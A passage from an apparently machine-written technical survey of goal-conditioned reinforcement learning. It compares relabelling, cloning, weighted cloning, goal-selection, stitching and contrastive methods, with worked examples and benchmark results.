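- GCSL clones relabelled attempts.
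- Weighted GCSL does the same but gives more weight to actions that a learned value rates highly.
- HER DQN combines relabelling with a deep Q-network.
- HER A2C combines relabelling with an actor-critic method that draws its actions at random from the policy's probabilities.
- Contrastive GCRL learns to tell the states that followed an action from states in other trajectories.
- GCSL-NF adds a training signal based on how far each attempt ended from its commanded goal.

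These are the average final distances from the goal in the first version of the paper, from September 2025:

| Method | Ordinary start | Corrupted start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSL-NF | 0.09 | 0.11 | Recovered |
| Contrastive GCRL | 0.07 | 0.11 | Recovered |
| HER A2C | 0.16 | 0.75 | Partly recovered |
| Weighted GCSL | 0.13 | 0.76 | Partly recovered |
| GCSL | 0.19 | 1.18 | Stuck |
| HER DQN | 0.07 | 1.19 | Stuck |

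Starting points and goals are spread evenly over the map, so an agent that never moved would end about 1.04 from its goal on average, and one that always walked right until it hit the edge would end about 1.30 away. GCSL and HER DQN therefore did worse than standing still. An agent that ignored its goal and went to the centre of the map would average about 0.77, so the two partial recoveries may not involve much goal-reaching. HER A2C's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.02 for GCSL.

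The poor result for HER DQN is weak evidence about HER in general, because its agent rarely explored. It took a random action with probability ε = 0.001, or about once in 20 attempts of 50 steps, whereas the agent in the original HER experiments with the robot arm did so 20% of the time. Even so, it is slightly surprising that the agent stayed stuck. Its reward was minus the distance to the goal, so if its values had been stored in a table, walking the wrong way would have lowered the value of "right" until another action looked better, but in a network the values of all the actions can fall together.

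The comparison between the two versions of GCSL is also uneven. In the other tasks, GCSL began with 200 random attempts, but Zhang and colleagues left these out when they corrupted the policy. They don't mention doing the same for weighted GCSL, so its advantage may come from the random attempts rather than its weights.

### Goals that move after training

A habit can also come from successful training. In a second test, in the current version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues moved the goals to the opposite room after 20,000 attempts. By then, the agent had learned routes that suited the old goals, and most of its stored data described those routes. If the buffer keeps everything, the next 1,000 attempts make up less than 5% of the stored attempts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GCSL-NF lets an agent adapt again when conditions change after training.

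*Action entropy* measures how varied a policy's choices are, which helps show whether an agent is still trying alternatives. For a walker with two actions, it is 1 bit if both are equally likely, 0.29 bits if one has probability 0.05, and 0 if the walker always does the same thing. A policy that has mastered its goals also has low entropy, so low entropy is a warning sign of a bad habit only when the agent also remains far from its goal. If entropy rises after the goals move, the agent has become less committed to its old actions.

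Zhang and colleagues designed both tests to expose this fault, so the results show that some methods can't escape a strong habit, but not how often such habits arise. Their other experiments suggest that a habit can form without being deliberately introduced. In a four-room map where the agent controlled its acceleration, GCSL settled on a poor policy without any corruption and ended 1.27 from its goal on average, compared with 0.39 for GCSL-NF. They attribute this to a lack of exploration.

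### Random actions, early or throughout

The simplest remedy is to start with random behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues used 10,000 random steps, enough for 1,000 attempts in the corridor. About 377 of those attempts would end left of the start, so the agent would have many leftward examples before it developed any habit.

A random warm-up works less well when the goal lies behind an obstacle or depends on a precise sequence of actions. Zhang and colleagues compared types of feedback on a map with a round obstacle in the middle. An agent that learned only from relabelled goals, with no warm-up, often got stuck. Random attempts at the start helped somewhat, but the agent could still settle on a poor policy. A warm-up also happens only once, so its share of the data shrinks as the agent makes more attempts. By the time the goals moved in the second test, 200 random attempts would have made up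 1% of the data.

Action noise continues throughout training, so it can also help with habits that form later. If the greedy walker takes a random action 20% of the time, and half of those are steps left, it steps left once per attempt on average. This gives cloning regular examples of nearby goals on the left. But the walker ends left of its start only about once in 6,800 attempts, because each random step is independent and the habit keeps moving it back to the right. With ε = 0.001, only about one attempt in 200 includes any step left.

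The continuous tasks show a similar limit. In the four-room map with acceleration, HER with DDPG added noise to its actions and ended an average of 0.46 from the goal, far closer than GCSL. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the noise, but DDPG also differs from GCSL in learning Q-values and using commanded goals. Neither method learned anything in a robot-arm pushing task, where noise around a habitual movement rarely produces a useful push.

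Ghosh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to attempts that reached unfamiliar places. This would make the walker's 26 examples of goals two cells to the left count for more, but it could not supply examples that the greedy walker never recorded.

### Commanding goals at the edge of experience

Another approach is to command goals that the agent has seldom reached, so that it spends more time where its data are thin. An influential version is *Skew-Fit*, by Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019). The program repeats three steps. It collects states by running the policy, resamples them so that rare ones appear more often, and trains a model on the result to propose the next goals. Each state s has the weight

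w(s) = q(s)^α, with −1 ≤ α < 0

where q(s) is the model's estimate of how common the state is. Suppose attempts have ended on cell 10 in 90% of cases, on cell 8 in 9% and on cell −2 in 1%. With accurate estimates and α = −1, the program would propose each cell equally often. With α = −0.5, the shares would be about 70%, 22% and 7%. A milder setting spreads the goals more slowly but depends less on the accuracy of q.

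Pong and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the proposed goals become evenly spread over all valid states, even if nobody knows in advance which states are valid. In their experiments, a physical robot learned to open a door from camera images in about five hours, without a hand-designed reward.

Two of the proof's assumptions are that the agent has some chance of ending in every state, which Pong and colleagues suggest ensuring with random actions, and that the states it reaches are at least as varied as the goals it receives. Without the second assumption, they note, a policy could ignore its goal and stay in one state however varied the goals were. The corrupted policy violates this second assumption. If it walks right when told to go to cell −2, telling it to go there more often only produces more walks to the right.

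Skew-Fit can help the 5% walker, however, because cloning has already taught that agent to step left for a goal one cell to the left. If the program often sets cell −1 as the goal, the agent will usually reach it, and some attempts will drift on to cell −2, which can then become the next goal.

MEGA, from 2020, likewise commands goals from sparsely visited regions. Rarity can be a poor guide, though. Bae, Park and Lee (2024), in *TLDR*, point out that a robot arm could keep seeking unfamiliar joint positions when it would learn more from handling objects. Their method instead looks for states that take many steps to reach from the places the agent already knows. It trains a network φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers. Training pushes random pairs of states apart while keeping consecutive states within a distance of about 1, so the distance between two lists approximates the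 smallest number of steps between the states. The novelty score of a state is

r(s) = log(1 + average distance from φ(s) to its 12 nearest neighbours)

where the neighbours come from a random batch of past states. The program commands the state in the batch with the highest score. In exploration attempts, the goal-conditioned policy heads for that state for a random number of steps, and then a separate exploration policy takes over, trained to increase the novelty score with each step.

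The separate policy weakens the loop because in some attempts it takes over almost at once, so the agent can collect new kinds of data even if its goal-conditioned policy has a bad habit. TLDR visited more of the environment than all the methods it was compared with in five of six simulated tasks with running robots. In two mazes for a four-legged robot, it was the only method that learned to reach a wide range of goals. When Bae, Park and Lee replaced the novelty score with other measures of novelty but trained the goal-conditioned policy the same way, the robot explored much less, both on open ground and in the one maze where they tried this.

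An agent can find a place without learning to return to it. In a simulated kitchen where the agent saw only images, TLDR's agent handled all six objects during training but seldom succeeded when told to reach a particular result. The learned distance is also the same in both directions, so it is inaccurate for places that are easy to enter but hard to leave. TLDR also needs a lot of data. In 12 hours of training in the mazes, it used 31 to 43 million steps, while PEG, a rival that plans with a learned model of the environment, used under a million. PEG learned more per step on simple tasks, but in the mazes it soon stopped finding new areas, even when trained for more than 72 hours.

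Zhang and colleagues still draw goals uniformly for GCSL-NF. They acknowledge that such goals may be too hard early in training and too easy later, and say that choosing goals differently, for example as TLDR does, could improve their method.

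## Weighting relabelled examples with a learned value

Commanding different goals changes what the agent records. Another correction needs no new data and changes how much each recorded action counts in training. GCSL clones the corridor agent's detours and direct steps with equal weight. Weighted cloning first learns a value that rates each relabelled example, then gives the highly rated ones more weight.

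### Three factors in one weight

*Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL* introduced weighted GCSL. Its policy maximizes the average of w log π(a|s,g) over relabelled examples, where

w = γ^h × min(exp(A), 10) × ε(A)

Here h is the number of steps from the action to the relabelled goal, so distant goals count for less. A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state:

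A = r + γV(s′,g) − V(s,g)

V(s,g) is the expected discounted reward from state s under the current policy. The last factor, ε(A), equals 1 if the advantage is above a cut-off and 0.05 otherwise. The cut-off rises during training until only the top 20% of recent advantages exceed it. This factor helps when there are several good routes, where a policy that outputs a single average action might otherwise choose an action between them.

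The value network trains as in HER, with the commanded goal kept in 20% of its examples. The policy trains only on goals the agent reached.

The corridor attempt from earlier contains two different steps from cell 1 that both led to cell 4. Suppose the values are those of the best policy, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival. The step right has an advantage of 0 and the step left has an advantage of −0.15. With the cut-off between them, the weights are:

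| Step from cell 1 | Discount | Exponential | Filter | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, reaching cell 4 three steps later | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Left, reaching cell 4 five steps later | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The step right counts 29 times as much as the step left, mostly because of the filter. The exponential has a larger effect if the agent can stay at its goal and earn a reward of 1 at every step, as in the paper's own tasks, because all the values are then ten times as large and the exponential for the step left falls to 0.21.

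The paper proves that, under certain conditions, weighted cloning gives a policy at least as good as the one from unweighted cloning. This does not guarantee an improvement over the agent's old policy for each goal, because unweighted cloning averages the policies for all goals. A further proof covers the relabelling step, but it assumes that the program accepts a relabelled trajectory only if its return is higher than that of every trajectory originally recorded for that goal. In the experiments, the program relabelled trajectories with random future states instead.

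The weights can also worsen the bias towards lucky outcomes, because the advantage depends on the state that actually followed. In the risky-jump example, plain cloning jumps 9% of the time when the agent has tried both options equally often. A jump that landed on G has a higher advantage than the first step of the safe route, because its reward came sooner. If the cut-off falls between these two advantages, the weighted clone jumps 71% of the time.

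### Results on fixed data

The paper's main tests were *offline*, meaning that the agent learned from a fixed dataset and collected nothing new. Random datasets came from an agent that acted at random, and expert datasets from a policy trained with HER, with noise added. These are average returns, where each step at the goal earns 1:

| Task | Data | Weighted GCSL | GCSL | HER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
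| Point: move to a target | Random | 44.3 | 30.8 | 45.2 |
| Arm: push an object | Expert | 39.1 | 28.6 | 31.5 |
| Arm: push an object | Random | 11.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Arm: pick and place | Expert | 34.4 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| Arm: pick and place | Random | 8.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Hand: reach with the fingertips | Expert | 26.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Hand: reach with the fingertips | Random | 5.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Weighted GCSL beat GCSL on all 20 datasets. HER scored slightly higher than Weighted GCSL on five of them but failed on the hand task, where its value estimates grew far too large. GCSL scored lower partly because the measure rewards early arrival, while GCSL trains only to be at the goal at the end. Each of the three factors improved GCSL when added one at a time, but the discount helped least. Relabelling also mattered, since Goal MARWIL, which uses a similar exponential weight but keeps the original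 goals, scored only 7.7 on the random data for the point task.

### Counting steps instead of learning Q-values

Weighted GCSL brings back the Q-value learning that GCSL had avoided. Hejna and colleagues get their weights from supervised learning alone. Their method, distance weighted supervised learning (DWSL), has three stages:

1. For every pair of an earlier and a later state in a trajectory, a classifier learns to predict the number of steps k between them. Its output is a full set of probabilities, p(k|s,g).
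2. The program turns these probabilities into an estimate of the shortest distance, d(s,g) = −α log E[exp(−k/α)], where E is the average over k.
3. The policy maximizes the average of exp(A/β) log π(a|s,g), where A = d(s,g) − 1 − d(s′,g).

Suppose half the recorded routes from cell 1 to cell 4 took three steps and half took five. The average is four, but with α = 0.1 the formula gives 3.07, close to the shortest. With exact distances and β = 1, a step right from cell 1 has a weight of 1. A step left leaves the agent four steps away, which makes the route five steps instead of three, so A is −2 and the weight is 0.14.

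In a deterministic environment with attempts of fixed length, this procedure recovers the best policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour. If the environment is random, a single lucky jump can be treated as a reliable one-step route.

DWSL beat plain cloning on 23 of 27 datasets and matched it on three of the other four. Its advantage was clearest with camera images and noisy data. On the noisier pushing data it scored 16.6, against 12.9 for weighted GCSL and 10.3 for GCSL. Weighted GCSL, which bases its weights on Q-values, scored lower than plain GCSL on all five sets of human demonstrations. On one task it succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 48% for GCSL and 47% for DWSL. Weighting works poorly when the learned values are inaccurate, and plain cloning is hard to beat when the demonstrator already knew how to do the task.

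### Do weights give negative feedback?

In one sense, the weights do make some actions less likely, because the probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. A clone trained only on the two steps from cell 1 would step left half the time without weights and 3% of the time with them.

But this works only if the data contain a better action for the same state and goal. If the step left were the only example for cell 1 and goal 4, its weight of 0.025 would slow training, but the clone would still learn to step left every time, unless similar examples elsewhere changed the network's output. Every weight in both methods is positive, so no example can directly make its own action less likely.

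No weight applies to the commanded goal of a failed attempt, because that goal appears in none of the policy's examples. Weighted GCSL's value network does train on some commanded goals, but its values affect the policy only through the weights on examples for other goals. Weights also cannot act on examples that the agent never recorded. These limits are consistent with the previous section, where weighted GCSL recovered only partially from the corrupted policy.

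### Which task was a trajectory best for?

Weighted cloning takes the relabelled goals as given and decides how much each example should count. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, derive a rule for choosing the goals themselves. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers, from an agent's behaviour, which reward it was trying to maximize. Applied to relabelling, it asks for which task a trajectory would have been a good attempt. The probability of giving trajectory τ the task ψ is

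q(ψ|τ) ∝ p(ψ) exp( R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ) )

where p(ψ) is how common the task is, R_ψ(τ) is the total reward that the trajectory earns on it, and Z(ψ) is a normalizing term that is larger for tasks on which high rewards are easy to get. Suppose a trajectory earns 10 on an easy task with log Z = 12, and 6 on a hard one with log Z = 5. If the tasks are equally common, the rule chooses the hard task 95% of the time. Choosing by reward alone would give most trajectories to the easy task.

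If the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal, the rule always picks the final state, so HER's "final" strategy is a special case. The rule and ordinary reinforcement learning share the objective of bringing the joint distribution of tasks and trajectories close to an ideal one where high-reward trajectories are more likely. Reinforcement learning does this by changing the trajectories, while relabelling changes the tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that relabelling by this rule never moves the data further from the ideal, but their proof doesn't cover a policy cloned from that data. In the two-action example, final-state relabelling follows the rule exactly, but cloning still lowers the success rate.

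On six simulated goal-reaching tasks, off-policy learning was at least as fast with this rule as with final-state, future-state or random goals. On much sparser versions of two of these tasks, only agents using this rule learned. The rule also handles tasks other than reaching a goal, such as running at a given speed.

When the rule is applied to single steps, it uses a Q-value instead of the trajectory's total reward, so it can choose a goal that the trajectory never reached. In a small grid, one trajectory ran from A to B and crossed another that ran from C to D. The rule labelled steps from A with both B and D, and the agent learned to reach every goal. With final-state relabelling, the agent learned to reach only the goals in the top row.

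### Joining trajectories

Going from A to D requires *stitching*, joining parts of different trajectories to reach a goal that no single trajectory reached from that start. Plain cloning struggles with this, as in the earlier example of one route from cell 0 to cell 5 and another from cell 5 to cell 10. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* why even unlimited data may not help.

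If one policy always walks the first route and another always walks the second, no trajectory pairs cell 0 with cell 10, however many the agent records. Supervised learning's generalisation guarantees cover only new examples from the training distribution, which does not include this pair.

Ghugare and colleagues found that earlier maze experiments, which had seemed to show cloned policies stitching, mostly tested state-goal pairs that were already in the training data. They collected new data in which each policy stayed in its own region, then tested two cloning methods on goals in other regions. Both did poorly. One was a *transformer* that took the history of states and actions as input. Training it on ten times as much data helped little, and adding layers did not help.

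Their remedy takes a relabelled example, finds a state in the data similar to its goal, often from another trajectory, and uses a later state from that trajectory as the new goal. For example, a step right from cell 0 with goal 5 can have its goal changed to 10. This improved both cloning methods on five of six tasks and raised performance by up to 2.5 times. However, it needs a measure of which states are close, and straight-line distance could join two trajectories through a wall. The proof also covers only one join at a time.

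Weights alone do not fill this gap, because weighted GCSL's policy still trains only on goals from the same trajectory, even though its Q-values can carry value from one trajectory to another. In Hejna and colleagues' two tests with the largest mazes, weighted GCSL succeeded in 0% and 3% of attempts, DWSL in 15% and 18%, and the best value-based method in 40% and 45%. Hejna and colleagues attribute the difference in success rates to a lack of stitching, but these mazes belong to a set for which Ghugare and colleagues found most test pairs in the training data. Poor value estimates may therefore explain part of the difference.

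### Supervised and value-based methods on OGBench

*OGBench* tests stitching more directly. Some of its maze datasets contain only trajectories of up to four cells, and the agent may have to join as many as eight of them. One baseline, GCIVL, learns a value and then, according to *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, trains the policy by advantage-weighted cloning. Comparing GCIVL with plain cloning gives a rough idea of the effect of the weights. HIQL uses the same kind of value but also chooses intermediate goals. The maze figures are for the four-legged robot.

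| Task | Plain cloning | GCIVL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, long trajectories | 29% | 72% | 96% |
| Medium maze, short trajectories | 45% | 44% | 94% |
| Large maze, long trajectories | 24% | 16% | 91% |
| Large maze, short trajectories | 3% | 18% | 67% |
| Giant maze, short trajectories | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arm: move one cube | 6% | 53% | 15% |
| Arm: move two cubes | 1% | 36% | 6% |

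Weighting the examples helped greatly with the cubes but unevenly in the mazes, where intermediate goals made a bigger difference. Plain cloning did better in the medium maze than the theory might suggest, so a network can apparently bridge some gaps between trajectories by generalizing. When the robot saw only images, cloning on short trajectories reached 67% in the medium maze, compared with 6% for GCIVL and 87% for HIQL. In the large maze, cloning reached 24%, close to HIQL's 28%.

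Newer work has mostly improved the values. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* raised the best average score on five of the hardest OGBench tasks from 55 to 64 in September 2026. Its method, DCRL, repeatedly splits a recorded route in half, learns the values of the shortest pieces first, and multiplies the values of two halves to get the value of the whole. A route of 1,000 steps then needs about ten rounds of combining, where ordinary updates may need up to 1,000, so errors have fewer chances to build up. Because this halving only gives values for recorded routes, DCRL adds a training objective that carries values between trajectories. Performance fell when the researchers removed either the halving or the added objective.

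*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) reports the best results on the harder stitching mazes. Its listed baselines are all value-based or contrastive, and none is plain cloning. Supervised methods have also moved toward learned values. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds stitching to supervised learning by estimating the probability of reaching the goal and maximizing it.

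Stitching may not require training one estimate on another, as Q-learning does. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) compared methods that do this with *Monte Carlo* methods, which learn values only from observed outcomes. Their agents moved boxes on a grid. In one test, agents trained on carrying boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a deep Q-network did this almost perfectly and two Monte Carlo methods did much worse, but with four boxes even the Q-network scored 0%. In another test, agents trained on moving two boxes and then had to move three. Most Monte Carlo methods did well, and larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method.

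Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested learned values in agents that collected 500 million steps of their own data. Ghugare and colleagues, who found that larger networks did not help, tested policies cloned from a fixed dataset, so the two results may not conflict. One of the successful Monte Carlo methods learned its values by contrastive learning.

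## Learning from comparisons with other trajectories

*Contrastive learning* trains a model to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that do not. For example, a photograph belongs with an altered copy of itself but not with a different photograph. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to trajectories. Its model learns to recognise which states followed an action, and the model's scores rank actions as Q-values do, without a supplied reward.

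### The critic and its loss

The critic f(s,a,g) scores how strongly a state and action are associated with a later state g. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers φ(s,a), and another turns g into a list ψ(g). The score is the inner product of the two lists: multiply matching entries and add the results. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a state s and action a from the replay buffer.
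2. Draw a *positive*, g⁺, from the later states of the same trajectory. The probability falls by a factor γ with each step, so with γ = 0.9 the next state has a 10% chance, the one after it 9%, and so on.
3. Draw a *negative*, g⁻, from the states that followed some other randomly chosen step, usually in another trajectory.
4. Adjust the networks to raise the positive's score and lower the negative's.

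The critic maximizes the average of

log σ( f(s,a,g⁺) ) + log( 1 − σ( f(s,a,g⁻) ) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into the probability that the pair is a positive one.

To find the best possible score, fix s, a and g. The state g appears as a positive with probability p(g|s,a) and as a negative with probability p(g), its share of all later states in the data. The terms that involve this score are therefore

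p(g|s,a) log σ(f) + p(g) log( 1 − σ(f) )

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(f) = p(g|s,a) / [ p(g|s,a) + p(g) ]. Solving for f gives

f*(s,a,g) = log p(g|s,a) − log p(g)

The score is positive if the action makes g more likely than it is in the data as a whole, and negative if it makes g less likely.

### Choosing the best action instead of a common one

In the earlier two-action example, action 1 reaches G2 with probability 0.4 and action 2 always reaches it. If the agent took action 1 in 90% of attempts, p(G2) is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. If it took both actions equally often, p(G2) is 0.7.

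| Data | Score of action 1 for G2 | Score of action 2 for G2 | How often a clone takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 in 90% of attempts | −0.14 | 0.78 | 22% |
| Both actions equally common | −0.56 | 0.36 | 71% |

Action 2 leads by 0.92, the logarithm of 2.5, in both rows. Changing p(G2) moves both scores by the same amount, so subtracting log p(g) cannot change the ranking of actions for a fixed goal. Contrastive RL trains an actor network to choose the highest-scoring action, which is action 2 in both cases, but a clone's choice depends heavily on how common each action was.

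In the first row, raising e to the power of each score gives 0.87 and 2.17. Normalised OCBC gets the same ratios by dividing the cloned policy by the average policy, so contrastive learning makes the same correction in a different way. But both methods need some examples of action 2.

The critic also counts unlucky outcomes. In the risky-jump example, nine out of ten positive examples for the jump are the pit, so the critic correctly estimates the chance of reaching G as 0.1. Randomness can still cause problems in practice, as in the maze with teleporters described earlier.

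### Why no external reward is needed

Eysenbach and colleagues define the reward for a step as (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is g. The expected discounted sum of these rewards is the Q-value, and it equals p(g|s,a), the probability of drawing g in step 2 above. The ideal critic is therefore the logarithm of this Q-value minus log p(g).

The program never computes this reward, because it gets the positive pairs directly from the trajectories. It also needs no rule for how close to the goal counts as success. The robot-arm experiments used a tolerance of 5 centimetres only to measure results. The implied aim is to reach the goal and stay there, since every further step at the goal adds to the total reward.

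Many later papers use a different loss, *InfoNCE*, in which the critic picks out the true later state from a batch of candidates. Adding the same amount to all of an action's scores does not change the differences between them, so the loss stays the same, but it can change how actions rank for a given goal. In the first row of the table, adding 1 to every score for action 1 would raise its score for G2 to 0.86 and put it ahead of action 2. Eysenbach and colleagues add a small penalty to discourage such shifts. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) uses a formulation in which the term left undetermined by the loss depends only on the goal, so it does not affect the ranking of actions.

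### Whose behaviour the score describes

The probability p(g|s,a) depends on what the agent does after action a. As with normalised OCBC, the estimate assumes that the agent then follows the average of its policies for all goals.

Suppose a left-hand door opens into a room next to g. The agent has mostly entered that room on the way to other goals, so it went on to g in only one visit out of ten. A right-hand door leads to g 30% of the time, whatever the agent does next. Ignoring the discount, the critic estimates 0.1 for the left-hand door and 0.3 for the right-hand door, so the actor takes the right-hand one. However, an agent heading for g would reach it every time through the left-hand door. Contrastive RL removes the effect of how common the current action is, but pooling data across goals still distorts its estimates, because many of the later actions were aimed at other goals.

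The average also includes old versions of the policy, because the replay buffer holds up to a million transitions. Strictly speaking, the method is on-policy, meaning that it evaluates only the behaviour that produced the data, but Eysenbach and colleagues reuse old data as freely as off-policy methods do. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) drops the buffer and trains the policy with PPO on contrastive Q-values. This removes the old policies from the average, but the average still mixes goals.

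An older method, C-learning, does estimate the Q-value of the policy for g itself. It trains a similar critic partly on its own estimates for later states, as Q-learning does. Contrastive RL is simpler and tended to do slightly better. Combining the two losses was consistently among the best methods in the 2022 tests.

To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues add the filter described earlier for normalised OCBC, again with a tolerance of ε. They also assume a perfect critic and a table of states and actions. After one round, the new policy's return for any commanded goal is then at most

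2γε / (1 − γ)

below the old policy's. For γ = 0.9 this is 18ε, when the best possible return is 1. Repeated rounds amount to approximate policy improvement, a standard procedure that approaches the best policy up to an error that depends on ε. The main experiments left the filter out because it could hurt performance, so the proof does not cover the algorithm that produced the results.

### The 2022 results

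The first experiments compared contrastive RL against HER with TD3, goal-conditioned cloning, and a model that predicts future states directly. They covered robot-arm tasks, a spiral maze and a U-shaped maze for a four-legged robot, with five training runs per method. When the agent received exact positions, only contrastive RL solved the hardest task, moving a block from one bin to another. It also did best at both pushing tasks, but the predictive model did best in the U-shaped maze, where a goal is only a pair of coordinates.

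With camera images as input, contrastive RL beat the competing methods on the three harder tasks, although it succeeded less than half the time on two of them. One image-based policy that pushed an object successfully in 78% of trials failed every time when the researchers changed the colour of the table.

The actor learned best when its training goals were random states from the buffer. Later states from the same trajectory worked poorly, perhaps because most of them are easy to reach.

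For fixed datasets, Eysenbach and colleagues added a cloning term to the actor's objective. On five of six maze datasets, this method beat all the others tested. On the two hardest, it succeeded in 49% and 54% of attempts, compared with 40% and 48% for IQL, a value-based method, and 32% and 37% for goal-conditioned cloning. IQL did not relabel goals, which may explain part of its deficit.

Fixed datasets bring another risk if the demonstrator could see something the agent cannot. If a driver turns left only when a distant gate is open, and the agent cannot see the gate, the data make turning left look more reliable than it is. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by learning a pessimistic model of the environment and drawing the positive examples from simulated trajectories.

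### Commanding one difficult goal

The goal-selection methods in an earlier section all vary the commanded goal so that the agent keeps meeting new situations. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) instead gave the agent the same difficult goal in every attempt and trained it on the results with otherwise unchanged contrastive RL. The actor still trained on many goals drawn from the buffer.

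Three of the four tasks used a simulated robot arm, which had to put a block in a bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze. An agent acting at random made 600,000 attempts at each arm task and 400,000 at the maze, and never succeeded. Contrastive RL first succeeded after an average of 9,329 attempts with the bin, 3,197 with the box, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze.

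The arm learned useful skills well before those first successes. It learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. Some of its behavior, such as punching the lid to flip it over, had no obvious connection to the goal. Once the agent succeeded regularly, it visited new positions less often.

Commanding only the hard goal worked considerably better than commanding a mixture of human-designed easy, medium and hard goals. This single-goal strategy did not work with other algorithms. SAC rarely reached the goal, even with HER or a hand-designed reward for progress. When Liu and colleagues replaced the critic's inner product with a single network that took the state, action and goal together, the single-goal strategy did worse than the mixture.

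Liu and colleagues could not explain why the agent explored so well, and most of their tasks involved handling objects. In the 2024 version of the paper, they gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze. The agent seemed to head towards it, got stuck, and left a fair part of the maze unexplored.

### How failures can steer exploration

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that assumes training aligns φ(s,a) with the average of ψ over the states that follow. The score for goal g is then the similarity between a following state s′ and the goal, ψ(s′)·ψ(g), averaged over those states. In effect, the actor seeks states that resemble the goal in the critic's representation.

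At first all states have similar representations, so they all resemble the goal. Training gradually removes features that every visited state shares, because they do not help the critic tell those states apart. Visited states therefore come to resemble the goal less, and the agent moves on to states that still resemble it. After the agent first reaches the goal g, g becomes a positive example for the steps that led to it, so the states on that route become more like the goal and the agent returns to it.

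Bastankhah and colleagues proved the first part for a simplified case in which the goal's representation stays fixed and the data do not include the goal. They then tested the idea on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using a table that stored a list of numbers for each state instead of a neural network. The states the agent visited most were less similar to the goal than other states were before the first success, and more similar afterwards.

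When the agent instead stored a separate score for each pair of states, it needed about 100 times as much data. This fits the explanation, because a failed attempt cannot change a separately stored score for a goal it never reached.

They also changed the representations directly. In a four-room maze, they gave one patch of floor the goal's representation, and the agent detoured there even in attempts that reached the real goal. The theory doesn't guarantee how many attempts the agent needs, and in the worst case the agent might have to search everywhere. The effect also depended on commanding a single goal. When goals were drawn uniformly in the four-room maze, the representations of frequently visited states stayed similar to the goal's, and exploration failed.

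### Very deep networks

Most reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers. In the work mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues used up to 64 layers in their main experiments and up to 1,024 in one maze. *Residual connections*, which add each block's input to its output, helped to keep training stable. These are the average numbers of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal:

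| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: push an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot: big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot: hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid: reach a position | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid: U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid: big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row shows a thousandfold improvement, but only because the shallow network almost never succeeded. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself at the goal, with 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over the wall of the U-shaped maze.

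Depth might help because the agent collects better data or because the network makes better use of it. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on data that a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow, so a larger network did not make up for experience missing from the data.

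Deeper networks were also better at joining trajectories. Agents trained in a U-shaped maze with each goal at most 3 units from the start were tested on goals up to about 6 units away. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, while networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the furthest.

Extra depth did not help SAC, with or without HER, or TD3 with HER. It did not reliably help contrastive RL on fixed data either, and performance there fell sharply in two of three environments. Extra depth also lengthens training, which took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024 in the humanoid's U-shaped maze.

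Later work suggests that much of this depth is unnecessary. *ANCRe* (2026) changes which layers are connected, and its 16-layer networks matched or beat ordinary 64-layer networks on four of the same tasks.

The contrastive loss itself may limit performance on long routes. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) argue that the loss spreads representations too evenly because it pushes away negatives that closely resemble the positive. Their critic instead predicts when the agent will reach the goal, and it can also learn from trajectories that end before the agent gets there. With 32 layers, it clearly beat 64-layer contrastive RL in 7 of 12 environments. In a maze made four times larger, contrastive RL succeeded in under 30% of attempts and their method in over 80%.

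The new method needs a tolerance for deciding when the agent has reached the goal, which contrastive RL avoids. It also did worse than contrastive RL on the hard pushing task, where the arm rarely touched the cube.

### What the negatives leave out

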